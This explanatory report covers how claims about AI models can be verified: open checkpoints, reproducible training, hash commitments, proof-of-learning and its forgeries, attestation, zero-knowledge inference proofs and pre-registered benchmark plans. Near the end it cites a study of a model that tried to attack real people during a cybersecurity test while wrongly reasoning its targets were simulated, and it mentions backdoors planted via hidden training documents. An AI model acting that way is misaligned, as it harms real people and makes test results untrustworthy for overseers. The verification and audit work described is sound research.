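Checkpoints let researchers find out when a behaviour appeared. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from each of several open models, including OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, to study the order in which abilities emerge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether post-training makes models invent more references. This requires the same model before and after post-training. Developers of closed models offer only the post-trained version, so the paper's main tests use open checkpoints.

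Releasing the training data as well can settle disputes that would otherwise remain unresolved. Developers often improve a model's performance in mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but some researchers found that meaningless rewards raised benchmark scores just as much. Perhaps the models had already been trained on the test questions, and any further training brought the answers back. Outsiders couldn't check, because the experiments used open-weight models with unpublished training data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models for which they removed overlaps between the reward-training data and the data from earlier training stages.

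### How capable fully open models are

Other fully open models include Stanford's Marin, the LLM360 project's K2-V2, the Swiss AI initiative's Apertus and the chip maker AMD's Instella-MoE. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the newest Swiss models, links to a list of the exact version and licence of every training dataset. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number per token.

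The best fully open models compete with open-weight models of similar size. The percentages in the table are from Ettinger and colleagues. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, have open weights only.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
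| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 67.4 |

Olmo matches Qwen in mathematics but trails it in science, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 chose and ran the tests, but anyone who doubts Olmo's scores can rerun the tests on it. Ettinger and colleagues call the Olmo 3 base models, the versions before post-training, the strongest fully open base models. An updated checkpoint of K2-V2, a model more than twice as large, has since scored higher than Olmo in mathematics, 72.9 to 61.9.

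The best open-weight models, from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are many times larger than any of these, and fully open models are much further behind the best closed ones. In the month Ai2 released Olmo 3, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on the hardest subset of GPQA. The claims that matter to most customers are therefore about models that outsiders can examine less thoroughly.

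### Why an exact rerun fails

The most thorough check would be to train the model again and see whether the same weights come out, but most people can't afford to. Training Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. A university with a single eight-chip machine would need almost 20 years to do the same training.

Even someone with the money would probably get different weights, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

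Training involves an enormous number of such sums. A chip splits each one among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. The same starting seed produces different random numbers on different hardware, and changing the number of chips can change the order in which the model processes its training text.

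Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites research in which two runs with the same configuration produced meaningfully different models. It also cites measurements in which a finished model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points, depending on the type and number of chips and how many requests they handled together. That is more than three times the lead in the invented announcement. PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same results only within one release on one platform.

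Exact reruns are possible if the developer plans for them. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and used it to train a small model called OPEN-1B. Anyone can replay a single training step on one consumer machine and check that the result matches to the last bit.

Training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much text as Ai2 had for OLMo 2 1B, and their model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The slowdown may shrink quickly, though. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips and is often faster than ordinary training, by using a number format with very few digits.

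### What a partial rerun can establish

The evaluation is the easiest part to rerun. Donaghy and colleagues ran Ai2's public OLMo 2 1B checkpoint through Ai2's own test software and got exactly the published score, 26.9%, on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The match confirms the score but doesn't show that it means much, since guessing would score 25%.

Outsiders can also restart training from a checkpoint if they have the weights and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes both. They could train for the next 1,000 steps on the published text and compare the result with the next published checkpoint. It won't match exactly, so they would have to repeat the run a few times to learn how much the results vary. A published checkpoint far outside that range would suggest that the developer had left something out. This check should catch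 a large undisclosed dataset, but probably not a few hundred extra documents.

A third option is to train a smaller model from scratch. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight recent Nvidia chips. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score, 56.5, to within 0.3 points. A laboratory that can afford to train only the small models could use the same method to judge whether the largest model's claimed score is plausible.

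Reruns also allow experiments. A researcher who suspects that leaked test questions raised a score can train two small models, one with the documents containing those questions and one without, and compare their scores. A difference would be evidence of cause, which OLMoTrace cannot provide.

### Reasons not to publish everything

Copyright is probably the hardest obstacle to releasing training data. Ai2 does not collect from sites that forbid it, and it lets people download its datasets without licence restrictions. But it can waive only its own rights, not those of the people who wrote the web pages. If copyright holders are already suing a company, releasing its data would also give them evidence they could search.

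Releasing training data can also compromise privacy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal details in the training text easier to find. Nobody can withdraw a dataset once thousands of people have downloaded it, and publishing hospital records or private messages is not an option. Ai2 has a partial alternative called FlexOlmo, which Danish researchers are using to combine expertise from several organisations without pooling their sensitive data. This protects the people in the data, but outsiders still can't inspect the data itself.

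The risk of misuse comes mostly from releasing the weights. Anyone who has them can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Publishing ordinary web text adds little to that risk, and a developer could withhold the small part of its data that deals with subjects such as dangerous pathogens.

Commercial advantage explains much of the remaining secrecy. Most organisations that publish everything are non-profits, universities, or companies such as AMD that make their money from something other than the model. Appeals to openness are unlikely to persuade companies that earn their money by selling access to their models.

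### Whether the weights came from the data

Publishing a dataset does not prove that the released weights came from it. A developer could train on 9 trillion tokens, publish all but a few million, and blame rounding for any mismatch when someone reruns the training. A few unpublished documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers.

Honest developers can also mislabel checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) notes that the main release of OLMo 2 13B is identical to two checkpoints labelled as coming from different stages of training, so at least one label must be wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes tamper-evident logs, which would make such errors easier to trace, but the developer still decides what goes into the log.

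OPEN-1B's step-by-step replay is much stronger evidence. Its developers published a fingerprint of the model's state for each of the 80,957 steps. If they had secretly added a document to one step, replaying that step would produce a different fingerprint, but someone would have to replay that particular step to find out. If volunteers checked 1,000 steps at random, they would have only a 1.2% chance of hitting a single altered step, and about a 71% chance of hitting at least one of a hundred. To be certain, together they would have to replay every step. They would also be relying on Gensyn's proprietary software library for the arithmetic.

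## Proving facts about a model without releasing it

Open release is the simplest way to make a claim checkable, but most companies that sell access to a model won't release it. The invented developer might still want to prove that its training data contained only 31 of the 500 test questions, or that the model that scored 86.0% is the one on sale. With cryptography and secure hardware, a developer can prove some claims like these while keeping the weights and data secret. Some methods require giving a trusted checker access to the secrets. Others expose them only to a sealed chip, or to nobody outside the company.

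### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a dataset of nine trillion tokens gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret file as a commitment. If the developer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the file since.

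A hash may not hide the contents of a short file. A 500-question test has only 501 possible scores, so anyone could find the score behind a hash by hashing all of them. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its training data on the day training ends, and an auditor asks to see the data a year later. If the developer deletes a few hundred test questions before handing the data over, the hash will not match. The developer can also prove that a single document belongs to the dataset without showing the rest. To do this, it computes the published hash using a Merkle tree, which means it hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. For a dataset of a billion documents, the developer reveals the document and about 30 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and anyone can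 use them to recompute the published hash.

A log becomes tamper-evident if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 changes its hash too, so every later entry must also be changed. The company that keeps the log could still recompute the whole chain, so someone outside the company must hold a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was live and who had approved it. With an outside copy of the latest hash, they could tell whether anyone had rewritten the log after the complaint.

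Hashing is usually fast, though not always. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the full state of OPEN-1B after every training step, which took about six seconds each time and slowed training by about a fifth. They expect to remove nearly all of this delay by computing the hashes on the graphics chips.

The bigger limitation is that a hash chain doesn't show that its entries were true when written. If an engineer tests 200 checkpoints and logs only 12, the chain will still be intact. The developer could also remove the test questions from its dataset, publish a hash of that version, and train on the original. To rule this out, outsiders need evidence that connects the hashed data to the weights.

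### Retracing part of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, proposed a way for someone to show that they had really trained a model and had not stolen it. The person checking the claim, called the verifier, retraces part of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records the settings, the pieces of data that each step used, and hashes of that data.
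2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come with a proof of their own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints, and picks out the largest moves.
5. For each of these, the verifier retrains the model from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one.

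Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept small differences. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on image classifiers, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The difference was about 0.001 when they retraced a small classifier one step at a time, but 0.955 when they retrained it from beginning to end, almost as large as for an unrelated model. The verifier therefore needs the intermediate checkpoints.

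*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed how to fake such a record with almost no computation. A thief who has the final weights draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones and presents points along the line as checkpoints. The thief also declares a tiny learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). When the verifier retrains from one of these points, the weights hardly move. The next point on the line is also very close, so the retrained weights match it within the tolerance. The fake passed even when the verifier checked every update. The paper also describes a fake in which the largest updates are genuine, so a verifier who checks only those never checks the others.

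They found that the first fake fails if the tolerance shrinks with the size of the update. The verifier then rejects the checkpoint if retraining moves the weights only a thousandth of the claimed distance. This stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop all future ones. Checking randomly chosen updates counters the second fake, because the thief can't know which ones to make genuine.

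### Proving which data went in

A regulator or customer usually cares more about what data a company trained its model on than about whether the company trained it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of verifying that data when the developer may be willing to use a lot of computing power to deceive the verifier. The verifier receives the data, the code and all the checkpoints, and has to keep them confidential.

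As a first safeguard, before training, the developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the documents. This prevents the developer from choosing a convenient starting point, as in the straight-line fake. It also makes it very hard to invent an alternative dataset later, because changing a single letter would produce a different seed and an entirely different order.

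The verifier then relies on models' tendency to do slightly better on text they have just seen. For each segment of training (the stretch between two checkpoints), the verifier takes 1% of the documents and measures how well the model predicts them at nearby checkpoints, compared with text it never trained on. The advantage should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the segment. Choi and colleagues saw this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in published models with up to a billion. These tests take about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting any retraining of suspicious segments.

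They also tried to cheat their own tests:

- If a developer joins two different training runs together to hide the beginning of one, the weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the supposed earlier segments.
- If it smooths over the jump with invented checkpoints, those checkpoints lack the expected peaks.
- If it skips some of the documents it claims to have used, too many of them look like text the model never saw.
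- If it secretly adds documents, the memory test finds nothing, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. But adding 5% of computer code to one segment of ordinary web text made the weights move noticeably further, and retraining that segment confirmed the deception.

The method misses small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, and it is a poor test for contamination. If the 500 benchmark questions average 100 tokens each, they make up about one part in 180 million of a nine-trillion-token dataset. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which developers now use for a good deal of their post-training, because the model produces much of its own training material and nobody can hash it in advance.

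### How many segments to recheck

Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so a verifier can realistically recheck only a sample. If a share *f* of the segments is false, *k* randomly chosen segments are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the verifier catches at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier rechecks 60, that probability is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. In a run of 2,000 segments, rechecking 60 takes 3% as much computation as the training did.

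As with OPEN-1B's training steps, random checks will probably miss a single false segment. If one of 2,000 segments is false, rechecking 60 of them has a 3% chance of finding it.

The formula assumes that retraining always exposes a false segment. If retraining exposes only half of them, the 95% drops to 78%. Honest segments can also fail because of rounding. If 1% of them do, an honest developer has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 rechecks. Exact arithmetic removes most of this problem. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, all 2,100 training steps replayed on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters matched to the last bit.

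Finally, the verifier must choose the segments at random after the developer has committed to its record. Some systems have no live verifier and derive the choice from a hash of the record. A dishonest developer can then make trivial changes to the record and recompute the hash until it selects favourable segments. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) assumes a developer could make 2^64 such attempts when the system checks a model's answers. If half of the computation is false, seven random checks would normally catch it 99% of the time, but Song's system needs 105.

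Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training. They tested this on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report that it adds little work for the trainer. Their system can also answer exact queries about whether particular data was included or left out, which helps in checking whether test questions leaked into the training data. An exact query would presumably still miss a reworded question.

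### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the owner of the machine can't read or alter. They can also sign an attestation of which program and data they loaded. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how a public agency could use this when a language model helps to score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret, so that applicants can't write for the machine, but a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether it followed its own rules. The design works as follows:

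1. The agency hashes the proposal as submitted. It then strips out metadata and hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The processor loads the weights, the software, the scoring rules and the standard instructions into the sealed area and computes a hash of them all. It signs this with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, along with a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
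3. An independent verifier compares the hash with the one the agency published when it adopted the policy.
4. The model scores the proposal inside the sealed area. The processor signs the scores together with the earlier hashes and a timestamp.
5. The agency puts the signed bundle in a tamper-evident log.

If the applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm that the approved model and rules processed the right file and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The auditor does not learn whether the scores were fair because, as Bicakci notes, a badly trained model with bad rules would still produce valid attestations.

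A developer could run a benchmark the same way, by loading the 500 questions in place of the proposal. Bicakci cites earlier work on "attestable audits" that does this for safety tests. An attested score of 86.0% would be good evidence that this model got 430 answers right under these settings. The score could still be the best of thirty attested runs, unless every run must appear in a log that outsiders can see.

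Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, firmware and resistance to physical attacks. Song adds that attestation works only on certain graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Attestation should take much less computation than the cryptographic proofs below, because the chip only has to run the model once. But Bicakci gives no measurements for the proposed design, and warns that long inputs and encrypted memory can slow a model down by an amount that depends on the workload.

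### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model with a certain published hash produced a particular answer when given a particular prompt. The verifier can check this without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

A verifier can check a huge calculation without repeating it. For a simple example, suppose a computer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the answer C. Repeating the work by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

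A language model's computation consists largely of matrix multiplications. In a full proof, the provider commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then answers random challenges that it could almost never satisfy if any step were wrong. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider mixes random numbers into its answers so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

These methods used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Since a model makes one pass for each token it writes, proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken more than 18 days. Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one, FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other and compares the two.

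| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.15 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | about 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts | about 44 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| What a standard proof covers | one token, the model's most likely next one | the whole reply, including any random choices |
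| Keeps weights secret | yes | no |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to process it, and FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long, according to Song. That is too slow for proving the answer to every customer's question, but a benchmark has far fewer questions. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving 500 answers would cost $32 and take one chip about 13 hours. Modern models often write chains of reasoning much longer than 4,096 tokens, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would rule out many tests.

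Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A developer that keeps its weights secret could use FlashProve instead.

Both systems first convert the original model to whole numbers to avoid rounding differences, so their proofs are about a slightly different model. Solberg's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, the converted and original models disagree on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on test scores is smaller. Two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, though a 1.6-point difference is more than half of the invented developer's 2.6-point lead. The proof would describe what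 customers get only if the company served them the converted model.

Song tries to avoid conversion by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling. The provider commits to the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the results along one path through the network. This takes far less computation than a full proof, but each proof also reveals the weights along that path.

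Proofs of training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and proving the training calculations for a 512-token sample takes up to 130.6 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need more than 47,000 years to do this for the 5.9 trillion tokens that Ai2 prepared for Olmo 3, so the method is only practical for spot checks.

### Whether customers get the model that was tested

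A provider can save money by serving something cheaper than the model it advertises. Song lists several ways to do this, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Another is quantisation, which compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer digits. Anthropic points out that a routing service between the developer and the customer could also substitute another model to cut costs.

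*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites two audits of commercial interfaces, by Gao and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, as showing that providers may serve quantised versions of models without disclosing it.

If the weights are public, an outsider can look for such changes by running a trusted copy and comparing its answers with those from the commercial service. A single different answer means little because a model's output is usually partly random, so the outsider has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the trusted copy answers "blue" to some question in 140 of 200 tries, and the service in 100 of 200. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A real test would use many questions.

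A difference doesn't show what caused it. The service may have added hidden instructions, or it may just use different chips, which, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes, can change the result even when the provider is honest. Substitution is also harder to detect if the provider uses the cheaper model only occasionally. If it did this for one request in 20, the 20-point gap would shrink to one point, and the tester would need more than 16,000 tries on each side to detect it reliably.

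More sensitive methods compare the model's internal numbers, or rerun an answer with the same random choices. According to Song, these work well for a verifier who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, but customers of a closed model never have all three. They could compare this month's answers with last month's, which might reveal a change but not whether either version was the one tested.

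Commitments work better for closed models. The developer publishes a hash of the weights with its benchmark score and attaches a proof or attestation with the same hash to the answers it sells. A customer who checks a few answers at random would probably catch a developer that cheats often. The hash would also have to cover any hidden instructions and other settings, or the developer could change the product without changing the weights.

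### What is in use

Hashes and tamper-evident logs are mature technology, and websites' security certificates already depend on such public logs. Attestation is also commercially available. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure runs language models inside secure hardware and publishes a policy listing the versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved. A customer can check the attestation against that policy.

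Researchers have tested the methods for proving facts about training mostly on small models or short fine-tuning runs. OPEN-1B, a complete pre-training run, is the main exception, but its data and weights are public.

Zero-knowledge proofs of answers are also at the research stage. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the largest system as a prototype. Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, not on one of its own models. The code for both FlashProve and Sable is public, so a developer willing to test and serve a whole-number version of its model could already attach proofs to a short benchmark.

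## Fixing the evaluation plan before the test is run

A cryptographic proof can establish that a particular model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly, but not why the developer chose those questions, that wording of the instructions or that way of marking the answers. If the developer made these choices after seeing some results, it may have made them in its own favour, even if every statement in its announcement is true.

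### Choices that move the score

Anyone who runs an evaluation has to make at least eight decisions. The table shows how a developer could exploit each one by making it after seeing the results.

| Decision | What a developer can do if it waits |
|---|---|
| What the test measures | Run a set of maths puzzles, and call it a test of reasoning if the score is good. |
| Tasks | Run ten benchmarks and announce the six that its model won. |
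| Prompts | Reword the instructions until its own model does better, and leave the rival with the first version. |
| Tools and computing time | Allow a calculator, or longer chains of reasoning, once these turn out to help. |
| Scoring rule | Accept "about 12" for "12" if this rescues more of its own model's answers than the rival's. |
| Comparison models | Leave out a rival that scored higher. |
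| Number of runs | Stop after a good run, or carry on until there is one. |
| Analysis | Average over topics instead of questions, or discard some questions as faulty, if this widens the lead. |

*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, points out that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer ran other benchmarks and left them out. Recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about this, or about why the company chose the benchmarks it reported. When they do give a reason, it is usually that the benchmark is popular.

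The scoring rule can affect a result more than anything else in the evaluation plan. A model that solves a maths problem usually writes several lines of working, and a small program then has to pick out the final answer. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing only this program raised one model's score on a maths benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6%, with every token of the model's output unchanged. This was one model on one task, but the 33.4-point change is nearly 13 times the lead in the invented announcement.

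These choices can bias a result even when the developer is honest. An engineer who gets a disappointing score will look for a bug in the prompt or the marking program, and will often find one, but is less likely to look after a pleasing score. Each repair is reasonable, but together they raise the score.

Trying many options also makes a false win more likely. If two models are equally good, a comparison at the usual 95% level will show the developer's model to be significantly better about 2.5% of the time. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such win is about 40%. Comparisons that use twenty versions of a prompt on the same questions are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but readers can't estimate it unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

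### What a score is evidence of

Deciding what the test measures is probably the hardest of the eight, because nobody can observe "reasoning" directly. Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality, and developed construct validity to deal with it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, treating each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", the ability people care about. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the problems require reasoning and the metric detects it.

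Researchers look for several kinds of evidence. For the invented 500-question reasoning benchmark, they would include:

- face validity: people who know the subject read the questions and agree that they look like reasoning problems;
- content validity: the questions cover every important part of reasoning, and not only arithmetic puzzles;
- ecological validity: the questions resemble the work that customers want the model to do;
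- predictive validity: models that score higher go on to do that work better;
- convergent validity: models that do well on this test also do well on other tests of reasoning;
- discriminant validity: the scores follow tests of other things, such as factual recall, much less closely.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is probably hard to show for language models, because larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

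A model can also get a question wrong for a reason the test was not meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured, machine-readable format such as JSON. A model may reason correctly but get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately or letting the model try again.

A correct answer can also give a false impression of a model's ability. Questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on them would not predict a model's accuracy with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

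A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well when it suspects a test, that is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, because it might have acted differently without the suspicion. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss for this reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The plan should therefore specify how to count these runs, or a developer could discard the embarrassing ones afterwards.

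### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers attend to construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. To qualify, a paper had to be about what language models can do, report results for at least one language model, use only text or images, and introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark.

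GPT-4o mini, a language model, applied the first three of these criteria and reduced the set to 522 papers. Its F1 score was 84% on a sample of 50 papers that people had also labelled. F1 combines the share of the model's selections that were right with the share of suitable papers it found. Then 29 experts, each in their own field, read the 522 papers and kept 445. One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and a second converted the answers into standard categories for counting.

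The phenomenon being measured was defined in 78.2% of papers, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, is understood in many ways. So only about 40% of benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities, so a single score could hide a weakness in one of them.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available datasets were the only source for 12.3% of the benchmarks and a partial source for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The other 84% did not help readers judge whether a gap like the one between 86.0% and 83.4% was due to chance.

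Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. This is a generous count, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, which may be better or worse. Still, this much misclassification could hardly turn 16% into a majority.

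Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist: define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They tried it on the maths benchmark GSM8K, which did fairly well. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, explained what they were testing, and compared models over several runs. But they did not analyse the errors or hold any questions back, and models later did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but want people to be clearer when they use it to make claims about "logical reasoning".

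BetterBench, a framework that Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, covers more of the practical side, with 46 criteria for a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Reuel and her colleagues applied the criteria to 24 benchmarks and found large differences in quality. Most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues note that 17 of the 24 also lacked scripts that would let others easily reproduce the published results.

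Developers who use somebody else's benchmark inherit its faults. They can limit the effect of those faults by writing down, before the test, which claim a good score would support. For example, 430 right answers on GSM8K-style questions might justify the claim that a model is better at grade-school word problems, but they are less likely to justify the more impressive claim that it is better at reasoning.

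### How large a lead would count

The plan should also fix the statistical test, because the same answers can look like luck or a real lead depending on the method. In the invented announcement, the 2.6-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the two scores are independent. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z value of about 1.1. If the models were equally good, luck in the choice of questions would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

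But both models answered the same 500 questions. Suppose only the new model was right on 32 of them and only the rival was right on 19. On the other 449, both were right or both were wrong, so those questions don't help show which model is better. If neither were better, each of the 51 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the numbers of heads and tails in 51 tosses has a standard deviation of √51, or about 7.1. The actual difference is 13, so z is about 1.8, and chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 7% of the time.

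That is still short of the usual 5% threshold. However, the developer could switch to a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new model is better, not whether it is worse. This halves the 7% to about 3.4%, and the lead becomes "statistically significant". A one-sided test is fine if the developer chose it in advance, but a developer who chooses after seeing the answers can pick whichever method gives the result it wants.

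The number of questions needs planning too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of size *d*, a test needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*d*² questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a lead of 2.6 points, *d* is 0.026. If the scores were independent, *v* would be about 0.26, and the developer would need about 3,000 questions. With pairing, *v* is roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree, here 0.10, and nearly 1,200 questions would be enough. The invented benchmark was too small to meet either requirement, and the developer could have worked this out before running the test by guessing the disagreement rate.

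Singh describes a related mistake. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then announce that it is as good as the original because the two scores are nearly equal. But a small enough test would never find a difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that the models are equally good. To show equivalence, a developer has to declare a margin in advance, such as two points either way, and then show that the true difference is very probably inside it. If two models are equally good but disagree on 10% of questions, a test needs more than 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that two-point margin.

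Singh examined 16 published claims of equivalence, using a plan registered beforehand. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none came with the question-by-question answers a reader would need to run the test. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of these, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

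#### Related questions and repeated runs

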